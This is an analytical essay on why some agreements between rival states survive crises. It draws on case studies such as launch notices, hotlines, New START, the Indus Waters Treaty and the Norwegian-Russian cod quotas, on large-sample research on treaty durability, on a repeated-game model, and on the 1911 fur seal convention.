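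Their main example of an ambitious failure is the Joint Data Exchange Center. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to run the centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems. In December they agreed on a wider system of notices before and after launches, which covered shorter-range missiles and space rockets. Talks on carrying out these plans stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. The two sides also disagreed about funding, taxes and liability for accidents. They kept negotiating under Obama and gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles.

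NATO and Russia built a system for sharing air traffic data so they could detect hijacked aircraft. It linked radar centres from Norway to Turkey and began operating in 2011. The two sides held three yearly exercises with it, but NATO abandoned it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

The Hague Code of Conduct is also broad, with 145 member states. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, but the code is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Throughout, the two countries kept exchanging notices under the 1988 agreement, so neither objected to announcing launches as such.

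These cases support the study's conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The joint centre never opened, which shows that an ambitious system is hard to start but gives little evidence of how long one would last. Only the air-traffic system ran and then stopped. The conclusion that intrusive systems fail when the parties lack a shared interest also combines two explanations. The missing interest may be the cause, and an equally intrusive system might survive where both sides strongly wanted it.

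The study itself describes a small agreement between the American and Chinese militaries that kept breaking down. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 requires little more than a yearly meeting about safety at sea, with no inspections and no change in how ships behave. China still postponed the talks indefinitely in 2021, and in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it cut off all defence contacts. The talks resumed in 2024. Alberque and colleagues quote the Pentagon's view that China uses military contacts to reward or punish the United States. This is an American reading, but it fits the timing of the cancellations. A regular meeting that demands little and involves no verification can be easy to cancel when one side believes that the other wants it more.

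### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required far more than launch notices. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two exchanged detailed data on their forces every six months.

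The treaty also withstood one serious break in relations. Inspections continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and stopped in March 2020 only because of the pandemic. In 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed.

Inspections made the treaty more vulnerable once Russia and the United States were on opposite sides of a much larger war. When Putin suspended Russia's participation, he said Russia could not accept American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russia's long-range bomber bases, which the treaty opened to American inspectors. The two countries stopped exchanging data within weeks. A launch notice gives a hostile government much less to object to because it doesn't let foreign inspectors onto its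 bases.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). After the treaty expired, Trump asked for an "improved, and modernized" one, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

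It is uncertain whether Russia had been keeping to the limits. The US State Department judged that Russia's deployed warheads had "likely exceeded" the limit at the end of 2025, but was highly confident that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*.

Negotiators took launch notices out of START in 1988, so the notices never depended on that treaty or on New START, and they have continued after both ended. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and its detailed rules for sharing data from test flights lapsed with it.

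### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some of the leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. The short agreement sets up a direct link for emergencies and obliges each government to deliver the other's messages promptly to its leader. The first version was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination, and the two sides have modernised the equipment several times. Running the line takes a small staff of technicians and translators. Operators send test messages around the clock, often passages from literature.

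American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft racing towards the ship were only going to help. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

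Other uses of the hotline achieved less. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to send a protest, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. The messages got through, but they did not change Soviet policy.

Saradzhyan also lists a warning from Obama to Putin in October 2016 against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Press reports at the time said the message went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had begun using for cyber incidents in 2013. If so, a channel for missile notices proved useful for a problem its designers had not foreseen, although the suspected Russian hacking had begun long before the message.

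The hotline between Washington and Moscow still exists, but in November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said it was not in use. Leaders now have easier ways to talk, and Trump and Putin have often spoken by telephone since 2025. Many countries have copied the idea. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen hotlines, but several work badly. China and India welcomed the opening of a line between their prime ministers in 2010, but it still does not operate. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan have had temporary lines, which they often ignored or suspended in a crisis. The line between the two countries' directors of military operations has worked better. On 10 May 2025 the Pakistani director used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop the fighting.

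### India and Pakistan: the lists and the rivers

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 in which each promises not to attack the other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of these sites, with coordinates, every 1 January since 1992. The exchange requires only a single document from each side a year. Neither side can inspect the other's sites, so neither can be sure that the list is complete, but a state that leaves a site off its list gives up the agreement's protection for it.

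The exchange has continued after wars, but no list was due during the Kargil war, which the two countries fought in the mountains of Kashmir from May to July 1999, or during the fighting of 7 to 10 May 2025. Both times, the governments only had to resume a yearly routine several months after a ceasefire, which is easier than handing over a list of nuclear sites while their forces are shooting at each other.

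Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan. Both armies were mobilising along the border in January 2002, but the two governments still exchanged their lists on schedule. They exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, after the 2025 fighting, even though Pakistan had announced in April 2025 that it reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India.

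India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after negotiations that the World Bank helped with. The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 percent of the water. India may use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for power stations that store little water. A commission with one member from each country must meet at least once a year, the two sides exchange data on river flows, and each can inspect the other's works. Disputes can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, and the two countries can end it only by signing a new one.

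For decades the Indus Waters Treaty was a standard example of cooperation between enemies. India kept making payments it owed Pakistan under the treaty during their 1965 war, and the treaty's commission survived that war, the 1971 war and the Kargil conflict. The treaty later declined gradually. India held up the commission's meetings for several months after an attack on an Indian army base in 2016. The commission last met in May 2022, and India asked to renegotiate the treaty in January 2023.

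On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the next day put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its alleged support for terrorism. The treaty has no provision for suspending it this way. India lacks the reservoirs to hold back most of the water, so the immediate effect was to stop the meetings, inspections and regular data. That August India warned Pakistan of coming floods, but it sent the warnings through its embassy and described them as a humanitarian gesture. In early 2026 India was still refusing to resume the treaty, which left it with almost no practical effect.

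The treaty had worked for more than sixty years, longer than the 1988 launch-notice agreement has existed, so it is not simply an ambitious agreement that failed. It failed under a kind of strain that the nuclear lists have never faced. Pakistan depends on the western rivers for much of its farming, and India is upstream, so India can put pressure on Pakistan by suspending the treaty, with little immediate harm to itself. India would gain nothing comparable by withholding its list of nuclear sites.

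### Antarctica and the Barents Sea

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it had 58 parties by 2025. It reserves everything south of latitude 60° for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and nuclear explosions. To verify compliance, states with voting rights may inspect any station at any time. The treaty also sets aside territorial claims without deciding who is right. Argentina, Britain and Chile claim overlapping parts of the Antarctic Peninsula, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing there.

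Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The fighting spread to South Georgia, and in June British forces removed an Argentine outpost from Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the Antarctic Treaty's boundary. The fighting did not cross that boundary. Delegates from both countries took part in talks on Antarctic minerals that opened in Wellington that month.

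It is hard to say how much the treaty helped keep the fighting out of Antarctica, because neither side had much military reason to fight further south. But the treaty had removed one reason, since nothing either country did in Antarctica while it was in force could strengthen that country's claim. The parties still hold regular meetings, though these have become more difficult since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

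Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea. The fish spawn off Norway and grow up largely in Russian waters, so either country could ruin the stock for both. Since 1976 a joint commission has met every year to set a total cod catch, which the two countries split equally after setting some aside for others. Each reports its catches and polices its own waters.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Norway joined most of the European Union's sanctions and closed its ports to most Russian ships, but it let Russian fishing boats use three northern ports. The international body that had advised on fish stocks suspended Russia, so Norwegian and Russian scientists began estimating the stocks together. In July 2025 Norway imposed sanctions on two large Russian fishing companies, and Russian officials threatened to close their waters to Norwegian boats. The two countries' fisheries commission still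 agreed on quotas that December.

The quotas required sacrifices. The cod limit fell from about 708,000 tonnes for 2022 to 285,000 for 2026 because the stock was shrinking. Catches would have fallen somewhat anyway with fewer fish to catch, but accepting cuts this large requires much more of the countries than exchanging information does. The commission is the closest real equivalent of an ambitious fishery agreement, and it has kept working during the worst relations between the two countries since the Cold War.

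### Which cases fit the pattern

| Agreement | Cost | Main benefit | Routine | Verification | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russia launch notices, 1988 | Very low | Tests not mistaken for attacks | Notice before each launch | None in the text; satellites see launches | Working |
| India-Pakistan launch notices, 2005 | Low | Same | Notice before each test | None in the text | Partly working; missed notices |
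| Russia-China launch notices, 2009 | Low | Same | Notices and a yearly meeting | None in the text | In force to 2030; no crisis yet |
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Very low | Quick contact between leaders | Constant test messages | Not needed | Available, little used |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists, 1988 | Very low | Some protection for nuclear sites | Exchange every 1 January | None | Working |
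| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | Very low | Fewer accidents at sea | Yearly meeting | None | Working after long breaks |
| New START, 2010 | High | Limits on the rival's arsenal | Inspections and regular data | Extensive | Expired |
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | High | Secure water supplies | Yearly meeting and regular data | Inspections and shared data | Suspended by India |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Low for most parties | No military contest over claims | Regular meetings | Inspections at any time | Working |
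| Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission, 1975 agreement | High | Cod stocks that last | Yearly quotas | Catch reports and patrols | Working |

The US-China maritime talks and the Norwegian-Russian commission fit the pattern worst. The talks had almost everything that should help an agreement last, but China still stopped them for long periods. The commission places heavy demands on both countries and checks their catches, but it has not missed a year. The Antarctic Treaty has also lasted with many parties and every station open to inspectors, although it requires little of states that never wanted military bases there.

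Whether an agreement lasts may depend less on its size than on who loses when one side stops. A government that doesn't announce a missile test risks a dangerous misunderstanding about its own missile, and a government that overfishes the Barents Sea loses its own cod. India stopped sharing river data and China stopped meeting American officers, each expecting the other side to mind more. However, this explanation was formed after the events, and Russia's threat to abandon the fisheries arrangements shows that mutual loss does not entirely remove the temptation to leave.

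Some of these agreements also faced harder tests than others. Only India and Pakistan, and Argentina and Britain, fought each other directly while their agreements were in force. The United States and Russia have been through proxy wars and sanctions, but nobody knows whether Russia would send launch notices to Washington if the two were at war.

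## Is the pattern real, or a result of which agreements are counted?

Most of the cases so far are ones that diplomats and historians already thought worth describing, and a list made that way can mislead. Suppose rival governments signed 100 narrow agreements and 20 ambitious ones, and that 30 of the narrow ones and 8 of the ambitious ones still work fifty years later. The ambitious agreements survived more often, at 40 percent against 30 percent, but a list of survivors would make narrow agreements look more durable because governments signed five times as many of them. Avoiding this mistake, which statisticians call survivorship bias, requires counting the agreements that ended, too.

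Narrow agreements that have failed are hard to count because governments tend to neglect them rather than formally withdraw. Histories therefore cover most of the ambitious failures but few of the narrow ones. The eight Moscow agreements largely avoid this problem because they are grouped by the summit that produced them, regardless of how long they lasted, and two of the four modest cooperation accords lapsed within ten years. But the launch notices and the nuclear lists are well known partly because they have lasted.

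### Why easy treaties have good records

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, reported that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little threat of punishment. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change, and recommended advice and discussion rather than sanctions. Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly comply but rejected the conclusion that punishment matters little.

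"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" compares treaties to school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

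The argument then turns to what makes a treaty hard to keep. Take two countries that would both be better off with lower tariffs. Each would do better still if it kept its own tariffs high while the other cut. In the standard form of this problem, a threat to suspend the treaty deters cheating if

G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here G is what a country gains by cheating for one period, B is what the treaty is worth to that country in each normal period, and T is the number of periods for which the other side suspends the treaty. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. The cheating country then loses about 1.85 times B from a two-period suspension and 19 times B from a permanent one.

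As the tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat (G) grows faster than the benefit of cooperating (B). In the paper's example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country wants, but the conclusion requires only that G grow faster than B.

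If states are reluctant to punish each other, they will mostly sign shallow treaties and comply with them. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under more demanding treaties. Downs and colleagues found that American arms agreements since 1945 mostly fit this account. SALT II, the 1979 successor to the Interim Agreement, cut the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers after the First World War, was much more demanding, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States built two carriers of about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan violated the treaty systematically and often in secret.

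Their best evidence that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement came from trade. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments and founded the World Trade Organization, they removed the veto and made approval of retaliation nearly automatic. The later history complicates this example, because the United States came to resent the rulings and attacked the enforcement system that had made the deeper agreement possible. It blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases.

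### Replies to the argument

Downs and colleagues conceded that three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any provision for punishment: the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and START, which cut warheads by about 40 percent. They answered that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts might have come anyway. That is plausible for the early 1990s, but it doesn't explain why members of the Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission have accepted steep cuts in their catch without a formal system of sanctions.

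The absence of a punishment clause is also weak evidence that violations go unpunished. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes deliberately leave such clauses out, and asks why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has none while a series of coffee agreements set out penalties in detail. Governments have imposed severe sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes, so a state considering breaking the treaty has good reason to expect a penalty.

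Another reply concerns who joins. Downs and colleagues suspected, but did not claim to know, that deep agreements need few members and that large ones end up shallow. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later tested the idea on more than 200 global environmental treaties. States were less likely to join treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter them. Offers of assistance, such as money or technology, made them more likely to join. This suggests that governments worry more about a treaty's obligations than about its monitoring and enforcement.

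The argument also applies only where states gain from cheating, and they rarely gain by breaking an agreement to give notice of missile tests. An agreement like this can be shallow and still valuable, and Downs and colleagues accept that there is nothing wrong with such treaties in themselves.

Shallow agreements may last because governments have little reason to leave them, which supports the pattern but makes it less impressive. But if governments avoid ambitious agreements that they expect to fail, the ambitious ones they do sign are those most likely to last. A count of signed agreements would then make ambition look safer than it is. A count of agreements that started work would also leave out the planned American-Russian centre for sharing early-warning data, which never opened.

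### What large samples show

Some researchers have avoided hand-picking cases by studying hundreds or thousands of agreements. They usually use survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that risk varies with the agreement's features.

Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, applied the method to all 7,966 American agreements that appeared in the government's official list between 1982 and 2012. Agreements that went through the Senate as treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after allowing for differences in subject and partner country. He attributes this to the political effort Senate approval requires, which a president is more likely to make for a promise he means to keep. If he is right, agreements that take less political effort to make are also easier to drop.

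The result depends on counting every agreement that disappears from the list as a failure. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that many agreements end because their parties planned for them to end. For example, the United States and Taiwan signed four agreements on food sales between 1957 and 1967, each adjusted to current needs. Nyarko's method counts such a series as repeated failures, although it is one lasting arrangement.

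Her evidence comes from 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations treaty collection, which avoids the bias towards famous cases. Agreements with a planned end outnumber permanent ones, making up over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book. About 70 percent of the agreements allow withdrawal. She argues that governments choose a fixed term when they can't predict how the benefits will be distributed. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporter a quota, and later versions cut Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 percent as African production grew. Exporters would probably never have accepted permanent quotas.

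Koremenos also points out that an agreement may be permanent because it requires so little. She considers the coffee agreements, which have expired, a deeper commitment than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. If governments put end dates on demanding agreements and leave undemanding ones open-ended, the undemanding ones will stay in force longer even if both kinds work equally well. New START had a fixed term and the 1988 launch-notice agreement does not, which explains part of the difference in how long they lasted. But the end of New START was more than a planned expiry, since Russia had already suspended it and nothing replaced it.

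### How international organisations die

The widest count covers organisations rather than agreements. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental bodies founded since 1815, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. She counted a body as dead if it had been inactive for more than ten years, even if it still existed on paper. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had died. Their average age at death was 23, and 22 percent died within ten years of founding. Only four died because their founding treaties expired, while 48 fell into disuse.

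Technical and scientific bodies had the lowest risk of ending in any given year, about 40 percent below that of economic organisations. The risk for security organisations was nearly 80 percent higher than for economic ones, if organisations replaced by a successor are counted as surviving. The First World War gave a sharper test. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted how many of the 47 organisations that existed when it began stopped working during the war or in the ten years after the peace settlement.

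| Main purpose | Existing in 1914 | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| Social | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Economic | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Judicial or general | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The groups are small, but several of the technical bodies have lasted more than a century. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865, the Universal Postal Union from 1874 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures from 1875. They do narrow work that is useful to every member and rarely worth a political fight.

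Narrowness itself did less to protect organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that bodies with several broad functions survived better than specialised ones, but in her regression the estimated effect of narrow scope is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some very narrow bodies, such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries (1974–1996), ended when their one subject stopped mattering or their market changed. Two of the three European organisations that survived the First World War, the commissions that ran navigation on the Rhine and the Danube, had strong powers over their members. The Danube commission had its own ships, police and courts.

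Organisations with more members also survived better, which seems to conflict with the Pacific Forum study's view that agreements between two countries last longest. But the two may not conflict, since organisations that work well attract members, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded two-party agreements. That exclusion also means her figures aren't direct evidence about the hotline, the launch notices or the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

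An international organisation can survive on paper after it has largely stopped working. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She used a standard economic model to predict how much their members should trade, given their size, distance and shared history. If an organisation's members still met but traded less than predicted, she classed it as a "zombie". By this test, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. One of her examples is the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped meeting in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012.

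Low trade is a rough measure, since members can trade little for reasons that no secretariat controls. Still, all 70 organisations aimed at free trade, so their stated goals can't explain the difference between the living and the zombies. Gray attributes it to the quality and independence of the staff. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM, based in Guyana, struggled to fill senior posts as conditions in the capital worsened. Her theory applies less well to an exchange of notices, which needs only a few officials and no headquarters.

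*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* concludes that an organisation is more likely to die as the share of members that leave rises, but that the exit of a region's dominant state is associated with survival, partly because many such states return, often after reforms. An agreement between two states, by contrast, ends when either one leaves. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it still has more than 150 parties.

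### Do stronger agreements last or work better?

Ceasefires give the clearest evidence against the idea that modest agreements last longest. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for disputes all helped. Enemies who are tired of fighting might accept such measures but would have stayed at peace without them, so she controlled for how deadly the war was, how decisively one side had won and the balance of power between them. Controls can't fully rule this out, but her result makes it hard to argue that rivals do best by asking as little as possible of each other.

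A treaty can last without achieving its aims. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on whether treaties work as intended. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, they found 224 quantitative evaluations and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective, which supports Downs and colleagues. However, the review covers only treaties that researchers had chosen to evaluate, out of more than 250,000 that exist. Small exchanges of notices seldom produce figures that researchers could evaluate this way.

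### Two ambitious treaties and a grain deal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, provides for inspections, and has almost every state as a party. Many members had little to give up, but South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991, and Ukraine agreed to part with the Soviet warheads on its territory. The treaty began with a 25-year term because states such as West Germany and Italy would not commit to it indefinitely when the future was so uncertain, and in 1995 its parties made it permanent. In its first 55 years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving. The treaty has been less successful at getting the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm, and its review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

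The Chemical Weapons Convention is more ambitious still. In force since 1997, it bans an entire class of weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks and opens their chemical industries to inspection. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but inspections have continued. Both treaties bind many states, most of which are not rivals, so they are weaker evidence about Washington and Beijing than a treaty between two hostile governments would be.

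The Black Sea grain deal was a narrow agreement that lasted less than a year. On 22 July 2022 Russia and Ukraine signed matching agreements with Turkey and the United Nations that let ships carry grain from three Ukrainian ports. Inspectors from all four sides checked the ships near Istanbul. The deal ran for 120 days at a time at first, and ships carried almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food under it. Russia suspended its participation for a few days that autumn after an attack on its fleet, then agreed to shorter extensions, complaining that sanctions still hampered its own exports. On 17 July 2023 it refused to extend the deal again.

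The deal covered one activity in one stretch of sea, but it was not narrow in the full sense because it still required a large concession from one side. Russia had to ease a blockade of a country it was trying to defeat, and it could withdraw that concession at the next deadline.

### A more limited claim

Nobody has yet fully listed the narrow and ambitious agreements between rivals and counted how many of each still work, so the general claim that narrow ones last longer is unproven. There is better evidence that rivals are more likely to keep an agreement working through a crisis if it deals with a technical matter, asks little of either side and gives neither much to gain by stopping. Narrow agreements meet these conditions more often than ambitious ones, but some, such as the grain deal, do not. Ambitious agreements can last as long where the parties still want the result, and between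 former enemies, stronger agreements have sometimes lasted longer.

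## How do low cost, self-interest and ritual help an agreement survive?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why rivals keep agreements that require little of them, and why a demanding agreement sometimes holds better than an easy one. It is less useful for explaining the role of ritual. The best test of that is the talks and hotlines between the American and Chinese militaries. They required little of either side, and some of the talks had regular dates, but they stopped working in several crises.

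### A model of repeated cooperation

Consider again the two states that share a fishery. Every year each decides whether to keep their agreement or break it, knowing that the other will face the same choice the year after. The standard model needs four numbers:

- **R** is what a state gains in a year when both keep the agreement.
- **T** is what it gains in the one year when it cheats and the other does not.
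- **P** is what it gains in each year after the agreement has broken down.
- **d** is the weight it puts on next year's gains, from 0 to 1, which Downs and colleagues wrote as δ.

Suppose that a single act of cheating ends the agreement for good. A state that keeps its word collects R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − d) after discounting the later years. A cheat collects T once and P every year after that, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

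d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is the temptation, which is the extra gain in the year of cheating. The bottom is the temptation plus R − P, the yearly loss from a breakdown. An agreement is therefore easy to keep when the temptation is small compared with the loss.

Suppose that under the agreement to halve both fleets, each state gains 5 a year while both comply. A state that secretly keeps all its boats gains 9 for a year, after which both fleets return to full size and each state gains 1 a year. The agreement holds if d is at least (9 − 5)/(9 − 1), or 0.5. Exchanging catch figures is worth less, say 2 a year to each state, compared with 1 without the exchange. A state that reads its neighbour's figures and withholds its own might gain 2.2. That agreement holds if d is at least (2.2 − 2)/(2.2 − 1), or about 0.17.

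In quiet times both states might have a d of 0.7, and both agreements hold. A crisis can lower d, because a government that fears war or its own fall can't count on next year's benefits. At 0.4, a state can expect a total of 8.3 from keeping its fleet small and 9.7 from cheating, so the fleet agreement ends. The agreement to send catch figures survives, because complying still brings more than cheating, 3.3 against 2.9.

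The crisis may also raise the gain from cheating. Catch figures might reveal how much food a country has, or a government might want to show its public that it has stopped cooperating with the enemy. With d at 0.4, the exchange of figures fails too if the gain from withholding them rises above about 2.67.

| Agreement | T | R | P | Lowest d at which it holds | If d falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
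| Halving the fleets | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Fails |
| Exchanging catch figures | 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | Holds |
| The same, but silence is now worth 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | Fails |
| Exchanging figures that neither state uses | 2.2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Halving the fleets when the fish would otherwise vanish | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | Holds |
| Using common signals at sea | 1 | 2 | 0 | Any | Holds |

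The numbers are invented, but the comparisons don't depend on their exact size. Multiplying all three gains by a thousand doesn't change the lowest workable d, so an agreement is not safer merely because its stakes are small. Low cost helps by reducing the temptation to cheat. But the unused catch figures take as little effort to send as the useful ones, and they need a d of 0.67 because neither state would miss them. The 1972 space and science accords may have been in this position when Reagan let them lapse. By contrast, the fleets sharing a nearly exhausted stock give up a great deal under their agreement but would lose much more without it. The Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission has held together in roughly this way.

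Common signals at sea need no threat to enforce them. A captain who signals a turn to port and then turns to starboard may be hit himself, so he does worse by cheating than by cooperating (T is lower than R), and the rule holds even for a government that cares nothing about the future. Economists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to do what the others are doing. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed that they would use a shared set of signals for chance meetings at sea, adapted from signals the American and Soviet navies worked out in the 1970s. But the rule enforces itself only while both captains want to avoid a collision. If one is trying to frighten the other away, the danger is useful to him and he is again tempted to break the rule.

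The model makes cooperation look easier than it is. Under the folk theorem, players who are patient enough and expect to keep meeting can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than a breakdown. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that governments can renegotiate. After one state cheats, the others may do better by forgiving it than by continuing a punishment that hurts them too, and a state that foresees this will not fear the punishment. He finds that two countries can still sustain full cooperation but that three or more may not be able to, which gives some support to small agreements between two rivals. Like Downs and colleagues, he finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most. The model also assumes that each side notices cheating at once, which depends on verification.

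### The fur seal convention of 1911

Governments can change the numbers. In 1911 four of them did so in order to end an industry.

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the rest of the year at sea. Most bred on the Pribilof Islands, which belong to the United States, and smaller herds bred on islands that Russia and Japan controlled. On land, hunters could choose which animals to kill. But Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals in the water, where they killed many pregnant females and lost many other seals that sank. The Pribilof herd fell to about 132,000 by 1910, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1961), although a later estimate put the lowest point at 216,000 in 1912.

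A simple ban on hunting at sea would have helped the Americans and Russians at the expense of the Canadians and Japanese. Suppose sealing at sea was worth 3 a year to Japan while the others held back, and 1 a year once everyone was hunting a shrinking herd. A ban without compensation would have been worth 0 a year to Japan, so Japan would have done better to keep hunting, however much it valued future years.

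The *Convention for the Preservation and Protection of Fur Seals* (1911) paid the sealing countries to stop. The United States and Russia would each give Canada and Japan 15 percent apiece of the skins taken on their islands, and Japan would give each of the other three countries 10 percent of the skins from its own island. When the convention took effect, the United States also advanced $200,000 each to Japan and to Great Britain, which signed for Canada. It would recover the money by keeping some of their later skins. It promised each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in years when it stopped the killing to let the herd recover. If the herd fell below 100,000, the United States could suspend both skins and payments, so Canada and Japan had a direct interest in the size of the herd.

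Other clauses made cheating less profitable. The four countries closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea and banned imports of sealskins without an official mark. The United States, Japan and Russia agreed to patrol the waters around their herds. Any of the four navies could seize a ship that broke the ban, but it had to hand the crew over to the crew's own government for trial, which made the policing easier for governments to accept. Indigenous hunters could still hunt seals from small canoes without firearms.

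In the model, if Japan's share of the skins was worth 2 a year, Japan needed a d of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5, to keep the agreement. If the import ban then cut the value of an illegal catch from 3 to 2.2, a d of about 0.17 was enough. A government giving up a whole industry would then be no more tempted to cheat than one sending a yearly table of fish catches.

The herd roughly doubled by 1916 and passed a million by the 1930s, according to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*. By 1961 it had reached 1.5 million. The convention was not the only cause, since the United States also stopped commercial killing on the Pribilofs for five years from 1912. But a ban on land would have achieved little while crews were still shooting the same seals offshore. The convention stayed in force through the First World War, the Russian Revolution and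 Japan's invasion of China, and it had only four parties. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* argues that when a great many countries share an environmental problem, they can sustain cooperation only if they gain little from it.

On 23 October 1940 Japan gave the twelve months' notice required to end the convention, and proposed terms for a replacement. Joseph Grew (1940), the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled a translation to Washington. Japan wanted to legalise hunting at sea, fix the total number of seals in the North Pacific at 850,000 and stop sharing the skins. No new agreement followed, and the convention expired on 23 October 1941, about six weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

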